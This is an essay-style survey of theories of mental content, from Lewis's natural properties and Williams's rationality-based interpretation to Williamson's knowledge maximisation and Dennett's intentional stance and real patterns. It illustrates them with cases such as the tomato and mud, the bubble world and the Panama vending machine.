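| Criterion | Does it exclude the mud? | Does it exclude the bubble? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent beliefs and desires | No | No |
| Natural properties | No | Not by itself |
| Contents inherited from perception | Only if the mud isn't red and round | Yes, if perception settles what distance is |
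| Good reasons for beliefs and desires | Yes | Yes, if she has reason to believe in distant things |
| Knowledge | Yes, if there really is a tomato | Yes, if the world really isn't a bubble |

### Natural properties

Lewis's own answer was that some contents are more eligible than others, because they involve natural properties. He developed it in reply to an argument of Putnam's about language. Suppose that one of Sally's descendants can speak, and that these sentences express everything she believes:

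- Something is a tomato.
- All tomatoes are red.
- Something red is not a tomato.
- Something is mud.
- No mud is red.

On a view that Lewis called *global descriptivism*, Sally's words stand for whatever would bring her sentences, taken together, closest to being true. In a world that contains only three pebbles, all five of her sentences are true if "tomato" applies to the first pebble, "red" to the first and second, and "mud" to the third. We can do the same in any world with at least three things, so she has claimed only that there are at least three things. Putnam's *model-theoretic argument* generalises this. If a theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, some interpretation will make the theory true.

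Lewis responded by requiring predicates to stand for natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. The first two pebbles may have nothing in common that the third one lacks. If so, "red" can't stand for that pair, and her theory may be false of the pebble world. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, explains why the best interpretation only has to come close to making her theory true. We find the natural properties that fit her sentences best overall, and then judge each sentence strictly. If "red" stands for the colour red and some mud is red, she has one false belief among several true ones.

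Putnam objected that any such restriction is "just more theory". Suppose we add the sentence "All my predicates stand for natural properties". We then have to interpret "natural", and we can let it apply to whichever collections of pebbles we have already used. This makes the new sentence true without excluding anything. Lewis replied that the interpretation has to *conform* to the restriction, not just make a sentence about it true. He is surely right, just as builders who have agreed to make a bridge that carries ten tonnes can't fulfil the contract by changing what they mean by "tonne".

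Stalnaker agrees with Lewis that there is no vicious regress if Lewis's own word "natural" also needs an interpretation. Anyone who explains how words relate to the world has to use words, and Lewis was not trying to convince a sceptic who doubts that we can talk about the world at all.

Stalnaker is less sure that the remedy works for thought. The restriction applies to predicates, but Sally has no language, and Lewis did not want to assume that she has sentences in her brain. If we have only her dispositions to act to go on, it isn't clear what to restrict. We could say that a set of worlds is a possible belief state only if some theory with natural predicates picks it out. Stalnaker thinks this is too weak, because the perverse interpretations don't seem to violate it. He would rather add a requirement about what causes beliefs, as in his own account of indication.

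The tomato example supports his doubt. Mud is about as natural a kind of thing as a tomato, and wanting to eat mud is strange without being gerrymandered. The bubble example is harder to judge. Karl's desire to be rich only in bubble worlds does look gerrymandered, but the bubble interpretation doesn't need that desire. Suppose being rich is worth 10 to him and being poor 0, whatever lies beyond the bubble. We can still swap his credences in ordinary and bubble worlds without affecting his choices, and his desire is then simply to be rich. His belief that nothing exists beyond a certain distance is also easy to state in natural terms, and the problem with it seems to be that he has no reason to believe it.

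### Good reasons

In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams builds up Sally's mind in two layers. The lower one contains what she perceives and decides to do. Williams adapts Karen Neander's account, which explains the content of perception by biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it has stopped. Similarly, when Sally looks at the tomato, she is in a brain state whose function is to respond to round things that reflect light as red things do, so she perceives something red and round. She is also in a state whose function is to move her hand in a certain direction, so she decides to move it that way.

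The upper layer contains whichever beliefs and desires would make Sally most rational, given the lower layer. Williams means two things by "rational". Structural rationality is coherence, such as having consistent beliefs and taking the means to one's ends. Substantive rationality is having the beliefs and desires that one has good reason to have.

Pautz's review *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams* gives another perverse interpretation. Sally steps out of the path of a rock that an enemy has thrown. On this interpretation, she wants the rock to hit her, believes that it is flying away, and thinks that stepping aside will magically make it turn round. These attitudes are coherent, like the inverted vole's, but she has no reason for any of them.

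Sally's reasons for believing that she sees a tomato rather than mud come partly from her past. She perceives only something red and round, and a ball of red clay would look much the same. But she has picked red, round things from vines before and found them juicy, and she has never seen mud growing on a plant. The best interpretation can still attribute unreasonable beliefs to her if no other interpretation fits her behaviour. If she kept plastering her hut with tomatoes and was always surprised when they rotted, we might have to conclude that she took them for mud.

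Williams can also explain why natural properties matter. Suppose we interpret Sally's concept of red as standing for a twisted property, such as being red if anyone has looked at the object and brown otherwise. She uses the concept to explain what she has seen and predict what she will see. Twisted properties are no good for explaining things, so this interpretation makes her out to be a worse reasoner.

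Pautz asks how this applies to concepts that we don't use for explanation. Why does Sally mean addition by "plus", rather than an operation that gives the same results except for a few numbers too large for anyone to work with? Similarly, her concept of a game might stand for a property that differs from being a game only in one extremely remote possible world. Williams (2021) answers in *Reply to Critics* that we can define arithmetic from logic and the concept of a number, so "plus" may get its meaning that way. He offers no particular account of "game" and relies on the general claim that the correct interpretation makes her most rational overall. This doesn't explain why the straight interpretation of "game" would make her more rational than the bent one.

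### Worlds that leave the evidence unexplained

Suppose a river flows past Sally's camp and geese arrive there every autumn. In an ordinary world, the river comes from mountains she has never seen and the geese come from a colder country. If the world is only a bubble around Sally, the river and geese appear at its edge without a cause, and the laws of nature stop there for no reason. Both hypotheses predict her evidence, but for Williams a good explanation is also as simple as possible and uses properties that are fit to explain things. So it seems that a good reasoner would believe that the mountains exist.

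She can't reach this conclusion just by conditionalising on what she sees. Let O be the hypothesis that the world is ordinary and B the hypothesis that it is a bubble, and suppose they make her evidence E equally probable. Then

P(O | E) / P(B | E) = P(O) / P(B)

If she starts out thinking the bubble is 49 times as likely as the ordinary world, she will still think so after a lifetime of watching rivers. The interpreter therefore needs a standard for the credences she has before any evidence. Lewis had already suggested one when he said that some hypotheses are too implausible for anyone to favour at the start.

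It would be too strict to require Sally to reject every world that leaves some of her evidence unexplained, because explanations have to stop somewhere, and perhaps nothing explains why there is a universe at all. A more sensible requirement is that she give less credence to a world that leaves more unexplained, unless it has some compensating advantage. This is enough for Williams's purposes, because he is comparing interpretations and any advantage counts. Sally would reason very badly if she were sure that the river came from nowhere. She would reason somewhat better if she had no opinion, and better still if she thought it had a source.

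A sceptic would disagree, because he thinks what we perceive gives us no reason to believe in anything beyond it. If he is right, Sally reasons no better on the ordinary interpretation than on the one where she has no opinion about distant things. Williams's answer to the bubbles therefore works only if ordinary scepticism is false. Most philosophers would grant that it is, but Williams can't then use the theory to refute the sceptic.

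Excluding bubble beliefs also leaves many perverse desires in place. Take Karl's donation to famine relief, and suppose he has a credence of 0.98 that his money will feed people and 0.02 that the warlord will get it. Here are two interpretations of what he wants, with keeping the money worth 0 on both:

- Feeding people is worth 10 and starving them −100, so giving is worth (0.98 × 10) + (0.02 × −100) = 7.8.
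- Feeding people is worth 0 and starving them 390, so giving is worth (0.98 × 0) + (0.02 × 390) = 7.8.

On the cruel interpretation, Karl's beliefs are just as reasonable. He thinks his money will almost certainly do good, and sends it because of the small chance that it won't. To exclude this interpretation, the interpreter has to say that some desires are unreasonable too.

Pautz points out that Williams has less to say about reasons for desire than about reasons for belief. He suggests that pains, pleasures and tastes give us reasons to want things, which would explain why it is unreasonable of Sally to want a rock to hit her. This doesn't obviously help with Karl, who will never experience what happens to the people he sends money to. Williams would probably have to say that Karl has a moral reason to want them fed.

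Chalmers doubts that morality plays any such role. We can easily imagine people with no morals, and almost as easily people who refuse to learn from experience. But we find it very hard to imagine someone who accepts that the fruit is ripe, and that if it is ripe it is sweet, yet regularly fails to conclude that it is sweet. Chalmers takes this as evidence that deduction and means-end reasoning matter much more to what someone thinks than induction, inference to the best explanation or morality.

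Williams could accept that amoral people are possible, because the best interpretation of someone who behaves cruelly may well attribute cruel desires to him. But Karl behaves exactly like a kind man. If reasons for desire have no place in interpretation, we need some other explanation of why it would be a mistake to attribute cruel desires to him.

### Whether this presupposes the contents

We have to know what Sally perceives before we can say what she has reason to believe, and what she perceives is already a fact about content. This step isn't circular, because Williams explains what she perceives by the functions of her brain states, without mentioning her beliefs.

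Sally's reasons for her beliefs about a tomato depend partly on what she learned from earlier tomatoes. We can't assume we know what she learned, so we have to interpret her whole life at once. We compare complete histories of belief and ask which would be the most reasonable response to everything she has perceived. We can do this without knowing in advance which history is hers. For example, a long experience of juicy red things supports "this is juicy" better than "this is mud", whichever she believes.

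A circle could still arise if facts about reasons depended on what people think and want. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, finds such a circle in Lewis's account. Lewis wanted the interpretation to assign Karl reasonable desires, in line with what is valuable. He later explained value by what people would desire to desire, so we would have to know what people desire before we could work out what they desire. The same problem would arise if an explanation were good only because people found it satisfying.

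Williams avoids this by taking facts about reasons as given. He allows that physical facts may ultimately settle them, but he doesn't try to reduce them to anything else. Chalmers objects that a naturalistic theory of content then needs a non-normative account of the features that make a belief rational. That is a huge task, and he isn't sure there are any such features. So the criterion avoids presupposing the contents of Sally's beliefs by presupposing facts about reasons, which may be just as hard to fit into a physical world.

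### The demon with the tennis racquet

Imogen Dickie raised a different problem in a 2021 symposium on the book in *Analysis*. As Williams describes her example, Sally watches some balls, sees the red ones turn upwards, and concludes that all red balls do this. In fact a demon with a tennis racquet is hitting the balls in whatever direction it likes, regardless of their colour. Williams had said that Sally's concept stands for red and not for a twisted property because red is fit to explain things. But in the demon's world, neither red nor the twisted property explains anything about the balls. If we tell similar stories about her other concepts, it seems she can't think determinately about anything. Yet Dickie argues that Sally is tracking a particular ball with her eyes and is surely thinking about that ball.

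Williams replies that Sally's conclusion is false but still justified. It is a good explanation of misleading data, and would not be if she had used a twisted property. He then admits a deeper problem. Explaining things by their colour leads to error in the demon's world, and it would be more reliable to use only properties that really explain something there, so he needs to say why Sally counts as reasoning well.

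Williams answers with an idea from Alvin Plantinga, that a belief is justified if it comes from a properly functioning system that aims at truth and reliably succeeds in normal circumstances. Williams adds that a world is normal only if every property fit to explain things does explain something there. The demon's world is therefore abnormal, even for people who have lived in it all their lives.

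This gives the verdict Williams wants, but I don't think it is a strong reply. He builds the result into his definition of "normal" and gives little reason to accept the definition except that it saves Sally's justification. He also responds only to this example, and doesn't rule out Dickie's more general claim that something might prevent people from responding to reasons without affecting what their thoughts are about.

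### Contents inherited from perception

Chalmers thinks Williams could exclude the bubble without appealing to such reasons. Suppose Sally can see things up to 100 metres away and perceives some of them as a metre apart. If her brain contains something like a word for this relation, and it means the same in thought as in perception, she can use it repeatedly to think about things 200 metres away. If she accepts an inner sentence that means "There are objects 200 metres away", that is what she believes, so an interpretation with a bubble that ends at 100 metres is wrong. She can think about the distant mountains in the same way.

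Williams replies that perception doesn't settle what the inner word means. A deviant relation could hold between two things if they are a metre apart and both inside the bubble, but differ from distance elsewhere. Every pair of things that ever caused Sally to use the word stood in both relations. We can enlarge the bubble to include her ancestors' surroundings, so that the same is true of every pair that played a part in their evolution. The facts about biological function then fit both relations. Chalmers could say that ordinary distance is more natural, but natural properties would then help determine what the word means.

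His proposal also requires Sally to have inner sentences. If she had only dispositions to act, some possible sentence about distant objects might have a definite meaning, but we would still have to explain why she believes what it expresses.

Chalmers suggests that when Sally takes her perception at face value, her belief inherits its content, so she believes that something red and round is there. This rules out her believing that there is only a brown, shapeless lump, but not her believing that there is red, round mud. To exclude that belief, we need to know what she has learned from other red, round things.

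For richer concepts, Chalmers prefers *inferentialism*, on which a concept gets its content from the inferences we make with it. For example, "and" means what it does because we infer "A" and "B" from "A and B", and infer "A and B" from "A" and "B" together. He develops this approach in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, where he credits Neander's two-tiered theory as an inspiration. The content of Sally's concept of a tomato would depend on what she counts as a tomato and what she infers about it. Williams agrees that some concepts work like this, but he doubts that concepts like that of a carburettor have a compact list of key inferences. His theory needs no such list, because it considers all of Sally's reasoning together, but it often can't explain why a particular concept has the content it does.

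### What experience is like

Pautz agrees with Williams that we should use Sally's reasons to interpret her, but thinks that many of them come from her conscious experience. He argues as follows:

1. When Sally sees the tomato, it looks to her as if something red and round is there, and this content is inseparable from what her experience is like.
2. What her experience is like depends only on her internal state.
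3. So her experience has a content that depends only on her internal state.

On Neander's account, what Sally perceives depends on what her brain states evolved to respond to. Williams therefore seems to have left out the kind of content that most naturally gives Sally her reason. She believes that something round is there because that is how things look to her. Pautz thinks there is overwhelming scientific evidence for the second premise. If two people's senses had evolved to track exactly the same properties of surfaces and chemicals, but their brains processed the signals very differently, their experiences would differ too.

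Suppose an exact duplicate of Sally forms by chance in a world with no other living things. If Pautz is right, she has an experience as of a tomato, and therefore a reason to believe that something red and round is there. But her brain states have no functions, because she has no evolutionary history. Williams accepts that on his view her experience represents nothing and gives her no reason to believe anything. He admits that he finds it hard not to attribute content to her, and equally hard not to think that something red is *supposed* to cause her experience. The second thought is mistaken, because she has no functions, and he suggests that the first is the same mistake. I find this unconvincing, because it is much easier to give up the thought about functions than the thought that things look some way to her. Williams also says he has no theory of what experience is like.

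Pautz also argues from the case of an imaginary planet where every object is black or white on the outside. Each black object has a red object sealed inside it, each white object has a green one, and a very fast chemical process links the inner and outer colours. When an inhabitant looks at a black object, his brain state responds to both the black outside and the red inside. Nothing about the state's function seems to determine which of them it represents. We might accept this much indeterminacy in someone's thoughts, but Pautz thinks it makes no sense to say there is no fact about whether things look black or red to him. He concludes that conscious awareness of a colour is a relation that we can't reduce to a physical one. This means giving up Lewis's hope of explaining everything about Karl's mind in physical terms.

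Pautz uses experience to say what Sally's evidence is, but he still needs standards of good reasoning to exclude the perverse interpretations. Her experiences could be the same in a bubble world, and a ball of red mud could look just like a tomato to her.

Pautz also uses experience to exclude interpretations that make Sally too clever. Suppose a hidden mechanism in her brain makes her scratch her head whenever there are exactly 1,920,762,973 grains of sand in front of her. We could say she believes there are that many and wants to scratch her head when there are. But it only looks to her as if there is a lot of sand, so she has no reason to believe there are exactly that many grains. Pautz concludes that someone with ordinary human experiences could not have such a belief without a language. On his modified theory, we attribute simple beliefs to people based on their experience and behaviour,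 and they get their sophisticated beliefs by accepting sentences of a public language.

Williams denies that language is necessary. A shepherd with no words for numbers might remember each sheep that enters a pen and close the gate after the eleventh. If her target changes sensibly as the flock grows or shrinks, we can reasonably say she believes there are eleven sheep in the pen. With a vastly better memory, she could do the same for millions. This seems right to me, and it doesn't commit us to the silly interpretation of the head-scratching, because the shepherd, unlike Sally, works out the number from experiences she remembers.

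Pautz gives a harder case for Williams, in which his theory *requires* a perverse interpretation. Williams assigns contents to Sally's inner states based on what they do throughout her life. Seeing a lion has always caused one of these states, which has made her run away. Late in her life, a pebble causes the same state, just once, and she calmly reaches for the pebble. Interpreting the state as the belief that a lion is there would make her most rational overall, so the theory implies that she briefly believes this, even though she sees only a pebble.

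Lewis was willing to say that the paralysed Karl believed there was a lion, but Karl had at least seen one. In his reply to the symposium, Williams gave up the claim that every believer must have a separate inner state for each belief. This allows for believers whose brains work differently, but it doesn't solve the problem of the pebble, because Sally does have a separate state in that case.

### Maximising knowledge

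Timothy Williamson proposed in 2007 that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person knows the most. Nobody can know something false, so if there is a tomato on the vine, Sally can know that there is, but she can't know that there is a chunk of mud. Likewise, if the universe extends beyond her surroundings, she can't know that it doesn't. So this rule excludes both interpretations, provided the world is roughly as we think it is.

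A rule that maximised true beliefs would also exclude perverse interpretations, but it would credit Sally with lucky guesses. Suppose a badger is asleep behind her and makes no difference to anything she does. Saying that she thinks there is a badger there would add a true belief but no knowledge, since she is in no position to know about it.

These rules give different results if Sally really does live in a bubble. If we maximise truth, we should say that she believes in the bubble. If we maximise rationality, we should say that she believes in distant mountains, because that is the reasonable mistake. If we maximise knowledge, neither belief would count, because the belief in mountains is false and the belief in the bubble would be a lucky guess.

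Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, proposes a revision that might settle such cases. He thinks the correct interpretation is the one on which a person has the best *dispositions* to know. In his example, a person at a railway station could rely on the timetable boards or on overheard conversations between staff. Although the boards are sometimes wrong and the staff sometimes right, relying on the boards is a better way to find out when the trains leave. Other things being equal, we should interpret the person as believing the boards, even on a day when the boards are misleading. Sally's habit of looking for the causes of what she sees is presumably also a good way to get knowledge, even if the bubble prevents it from succeeding. If so, we should say she believes in the mountains.

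Siantonas argues that this theory combines the strengths of the other two. Like Williams's, it takes account of how people are disposed to think, and Williamson's gives it a clearer foundation in the theory of knowledge. It concerns only what people believe, and he argues that leaving out their reasons for action is no disadvantage.

Karl's donation makes this hard to accept without a further assumption. Karl has the same beliefs on both the kind and the cruel interpretation, so he knows the same things and is equally well disposed to learn more. Siantonas assumes that thoughts are made of concepts, as sentences are made of words, and this may be enough to tell the two interpretations apart. If Karl's desire contains the concept of feeding people, and that concept gets its content from his beliefs about food and people, then he wants to feed people. But if he had no such concepts and we could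 go only by his choices, we could not tell from his knowledge whether he hoped to feed people or to starve them.

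## The vending machine and the Martian observer

If we can't tell from what Karl knows whether he hopes to feed people or starve them, we can look for another constraint or ask whether anything has to settle the matter. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett was content to leave some such questions open. He thought that we attribute beliefs and desires mainly to predict what people will do, and that more than one interpretation may predict someone's behaviour well.

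### Three ways of predicting

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting behaviour, which he calls *stances*. In the *physical stance*, we find out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, and apply the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, we assume that a thing will behave as designed. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone has filled the clock with liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance.

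The *intentional stance* has four steps:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will pursue its goals in the light of its beliefs.

In the second step, we attribute beliefs, starting with the truths that the agent's experience has made available and that matter to its interests. If a man watched someone load a gun, we need a very good story before we accept that he didn't know it was loaded. In the third, we attribute desires, starting with food, comfort, survival and the absence of pain. False beliefs and harmful desires need a special explanation. We also assume perfect rationality at first, and lower our expectations when we have to.

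These predictions are seldom exact. A chess player usually has many legal moves, and the intentional stance may only reduce them to half a dozen sensible ones. But we can often be confident about something less specific, such as which side a politician will take in a strike.

Dennett's earlier paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the idea of a system whose behaviour we can sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Byrne finds it unclear whether Dennett then thought that such systems really had beliefs or only that it was convenient to say they did. By 1981, Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict from the intentional stance is a believer, and that it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

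### What the Martians would miss

This seems to make belief depend on the observer. An engineer who understands a thermostat completely doesn't need to say it thinks the room is cold. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that we would be as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They could work out the future of Wall Street by following its particles. If we count as believers only because it is useful to treat us that way, then perhaps we are believers to one another but not to the Martians.

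Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. They can predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have used a different finger or different words, or a colleague could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same. At the level of particles, these events have little in common. A Martian who doesn't see that they are all ways of ordering 500 shares misses what the effect depends on.

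In another of his examples, a Martian and a human compete to make a prediction. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating the car's whole journey, including how it slows down at a junction and avoids a crash. He can't understand how the human made the prediction with so little information.

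Dennett admits that this story has a flaw, because a Martian who bets against a human already treats him as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. Dennett suggests that the human could disguise himself as a Martian. He also argues that creatures who make predictions and communicate must think of themselves as agents, so the Martians have the concept of belief and have just failed to apply it to us.

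Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* notes that critics have often been intemperate about the idea that we can choose the stance. Part of the trouble is that making the truth about beliefs depend on an interpreter sounds like relativism. Byrne shows that it need not be. If the truth about someone's beliefs is what an ideal human interpreter would judge, then an interpreter who disagrees with the ideal one is wrong.

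The Martian example gives us good reason to think that ordinary talk of belief captures a real regularity, but not that only one interpretation captures it. If we interpreted Mr Gardner as believing that he lives in a bubble world, we would make the same predictions about the car and the bottle.

### The coin machine in Panama

Dennett uses a vending machine to ask what fixes the content of a state when the surroundings change. A soft-drink machine in the United States contains a device that tests coins. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a state, Q, and the machine delivers a drink. Some worthless metal discs also put the device into Q. We would naturally say that Q means "quarter", and that the machine makes a mistake when it accepts a disc.

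Someone then moves the machine to Panama. It can't distinguish a Panamanian quarter-balboa from a US quarter, so either coin puts it into Q. In the United States, a quarter-balboa would have been as bad as a worthless disc. In Panama, if the owner wants quarter-balboas, these are the right coins and US quarters are the bad ones, even though the mechanism hasn't changed.

Dennett thinks that what Q means depends on the machine's function, which depends on what people want it for. If a Panamanian company chose this model because it accepts the local coin, Q plausibly means "quarter-balboa" from the first sale. If a prankster moved the machine overnight, we would be more inclined to say that on the first morning it mistakes quarter-balboas for quarters. But if the prankster's machine stays and the shopkeeper gradually comes to rely on it, Q can come to mean "quarter-balboa" there too. There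 need be no exact moment when this changes, and we won't find one by taking the machine apart.

Jerry Fodor told Dennett that the example was irrelevant. Following John Searle, he distinguished *derived* from *original* intentionality. State Q is about coins only because people built the machine and use it for a purpose, whereas our thoughts are about things in their own right.

Dennett denied that human thoughts have any such firmer basis. Suppose someone moves Oscar overnight, without his noticing, to the planet where XYZ replaces water. When he asks for water the next morning, we are inclined to say that he wants H₂O and is mistaken about what is in the glass. After he has drunk XYZ for forty years, it is much less clear what he wants. If the content of his thoughts did not depend on his history and surroundings, there should be an exact answer for every day in between. Dennett thought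 there was no more reason to expect one for Oscar than for the vending machine.

The vending machine got its function from people, and Dennett thought we got ours from natural selection. On his view, we are in effect artefacts that evolution designed as survival machines for our genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) wrote that the biology behind this suggestion was uncontroversial, and that he was astonished when philosophers dismissed it as too radical.

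The philosophers had some excuse. The Panamanian company can decide what its machine is for, but genes can't decide anything, so it is odd to say that the content of our thoughts derives from theirs. Dennett has a better case for a weaker claim. If content depends on function, and natural selection doesn't settle whether the vole is thinking of apple or only of something sweet, then nothing else inside the vole can settle it either. (Pautz would disagree in Sally's case, because of how things look to her.)

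### Lecterns and thermostats

If every predictable thing is a believer, there are far too many believers. Dennett's example is the lectern he is speaking from. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay where it is. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put and invented its beliefs and desires to fit, so they don't help us to predict anything.

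Thermostats are harder to exclude, and Dennett is willing to credit one with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But he thinks even this is too generous, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to different parts. At most, the thermostat believes that some unspecified thing has too much or too little of some unspecified quality.

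Suppose we improve the thermostat. We give it an eye that can recognise people huddled together and shivering, and enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. We let it choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. As we add more, it becomes harder to find any other job the device could do. Dennett says we will eventually reach a system for which a single interpretation is "practically (but never in principle) dictated". We can then say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He sees no point in the process at which belief suddenly begins.

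His answer to the objection is therefore that thermostats differ from us only in degree, but that the degree is enormous. He adds that a system needs a very complex internal organisation before we can predict its behaviour in many different situations from the intentional stance. (A machine that looked up all its responses in a gigantic table would be a test of this claim.)

This answers the complaint about thermostats better than it answers the problem of rival interpretations. Dennett shows that a complex system will work properly in very few *environments*, but it doesn't follow that very few *interpretations* fit it. Karl would soon notice if we moved him from the seesaw to the bottom of the sea, but if he stays where he is, his behaviour fits both the ordinary interpretation and the one on which he believes in a bubble.

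Dennett can exclude the bubble. His most basic rule is that we should attribute the beliefs an agent *ought* to have, and Karl ought not to believe that the universe stops a few hundred miles away. But then Dennett is relying on a standard much like Lewis's principle of Charity, rather than on success in prediction, which would not have excluded the bubble.

### Descriptions shorter than the data

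Some philosophers thought that Dennett was treating beliefs as useful fictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody will find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but it helps us to describe real forces. He contrasts it with an equally well-defined but useless point, his "lost sock centre", which is the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost.

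To explain when a pattern is real, Dennett uses a picture of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black squares. We could transmit the picture by giving the colour of every dot in turn. This *bit map* takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Describing the squares would be much quicker.

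Suppose that random errors have changed the colour of 1 per cent of the dots. We can describe the squares and then list the nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots, so the list takes about 90 bits. If describing the squares takes another 50, the total is 140, far below the bit map's 900. With errors in 25 per cent of the dots, a plain list of exceptions would be longer than the bit map, but the most efficient code would need only about 730 bits for them. At 50 per cent, describing the squares saves nothing, because the errors have erased them.

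For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Creatures with different senses might notice existing patterns that we overlook.

He applies this to the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. One rule determines the state of every cell at the next moment from the states of its eight neighbours. Anyone can therefore predict the grid perfectly, as the Martians can predict us. But about ten trillion cells could in principle form a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer who realises this can predict what the cells will do by looking for a good chess move, which saves an enormous amount of calculation. The prediction may be wrong if the program plays badly or stray cells drift in and break the machine.

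By this standard, beliefs and desires are real if attributing them gives us a much shorter description of what people do. Fodor thought beliefs were real only if the brain also contained a matching pattern of sentence-like structures. Dennett thought the brain might well contain something of the kind, but that this was a separate hypothesis. Many small processes might together produce roughly rational behaviour without any of them following a rule of reasoning.

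The test is easy to pass, however. Suppose that an interpretation of the vole summarises thousands of its movements. We can invert this interpretation by adding one instruction, to exchange "apple" and "no apple" throughout. The result is still much shorter than a list of the movements, so the inverted beliefs are a real pattern too. According to Geometry Matters, Millhouse has proposed a stricter criterion, on which the more complex an interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be. This would count only slightly against the inverted beliefs, because they require just one more instruction.

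Other philosophers use "real" in a more demanding sense. Mölder, in *Belief*, discusses Krzysztof Posłajko's *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), which argues that beliefs exist but are not real, because people who share a belief need not have anything objectively in common and the belief doesn't cause what they do. Dennett would reject the claim about causes. In his example, a sign that says "Free Lunch" draws bigger crowds to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo. The lettering matters much less than what passers-by come to believe, and he thinks that finding a difference like this means finding a cause. Mölder takes a middle position, that when we successfully explain something in terms of beliefs, we learn that some process in the brain was at work, though the belief itself was not the cause.

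### Jones and Brown on Ella

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do. To put numbers on the idea, suppose that she goes to work either on foot or by bus. Jones thinks that she likes walking, hates getting wet and doesn't mind being late. Brown thinks that she likes walking, hates being late and doesn't mind getting wet. Here is what she does on a hundred mornings:

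| | Mornings | Jones predicts | Brown predicts | Ella walks / takes the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, gets up early | 40 | Walk | Walk | 38 / 2 |
| Wet, gets up late | 40 | Bus | Bus | 2 / 38 |
| Dry, gets up late | 10 | Walk | Bus | 5 / 5 |
| Wet, gets up early | 10 | Bus | Walk | 5 / 5 |

Jones and Brown are each right on 86 mornings. They are both wrong on four, and each is wrong on ten more when the other is right. If they win £1 for every correct prediction and lose £1 for every mistake, each makes £72. Each treats his own mistakes as *noise*, meaning behaviour that his interpretation doesn't try to explain. When Ella walks to work in the rain, Jones calls it noise, while Brown says he expected it.

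Dennett concludes that there may be no fact about which interpretation describes what Ella really believes and wants. In his own, more dramatic example, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones does not. Even if she does, Dennett says, this doesn't prove that Brown had the better interpretation overall. Jones can count it as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Someone who examined her closely enough beforehand could have found signs of what she was about to do, but only by leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance.

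This is a different kind of indeterminacy from those of the gambler and the bubble. In those cases, the rival interpretations gave the same predictions about everything the person would do. Jones and Brown make different predictions and can still do equally well, because neither interpretation fits Ella perfectly. Since their predictions differ, Dennett rejects Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and centigrade, where switching scales never changes whether tomorrow is forecast to be colder than today.

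Jones and Brown may not tie for first, however. Suppose a third observer, Green, thinks Ella hates both getting wet and being late, so that it is a toss-up what she will do when only one of these is likely. Green bets only on the eighty mornings when Jones and Brown agree. If each bet risks £10 to win £1, Green wins £76 and loses £40, while Jones and Brown, if they bet every morning, each win £86 and lose £140.

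This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. With only two options, two interpreters with equally good records must each be right half the time when they disagree. If they are right more than half the time overall, they must be right more often when they agree. Someone who consults both can therefore always tell which bets are safer.

Dennett could answer that Green's interpretation is harder to use because she has to track both the weather and the time. He thinks we often accept more errors for the sake of a simpler pattern, and that how many we accept depends on our interests. This is reasonable advice for someone placing bets, but as an account of what Ella wants, it makes it harder to avoid concluding that her wants depend on the observer, because Dennett says that the choice between two such patterns "would indeed be up to the observer".

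Requiring the simplest interpretation that makes the best possible predictions might remove the choice. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later book of Dennett's, mentions a proof by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield (2001) that, roughly, there is only one simplest way to sort the past of a process into states that predict its future as well as possible, apart from cases with zero probability. The review doesn't say what this means for Dennett. The proof would count against Jones and Brown as rivals for the best prediction, but not against their decision to accept a few more errors for less work. The proof also identifies only which states predict what happens next, not whether a state is a belief about distant galaxies or about a bubble.

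### Two attitudes to a tie

Lewis took a tie between very different interpretations of a person as a sign that he had overlooked a constraint, while Dennett thought the tie might simply be the truth about that person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dennett in 2018 as saying that "there can always be a tie for first" between two interpretations. He allowed that one of them sometimes turns out to be much better, but warned against counting on it.

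Lewis and Dennett disagreed less than this suggests. Lewis's Credo covered only *perfect* fits, and Dennett thinks nobody fits any interpretation perfectly, because everyone is sometimes forgetful, tired or inconsistent. So Lewis could keep his Credo and still accept that there is no fact about whether Ella minds the rain more than being late.

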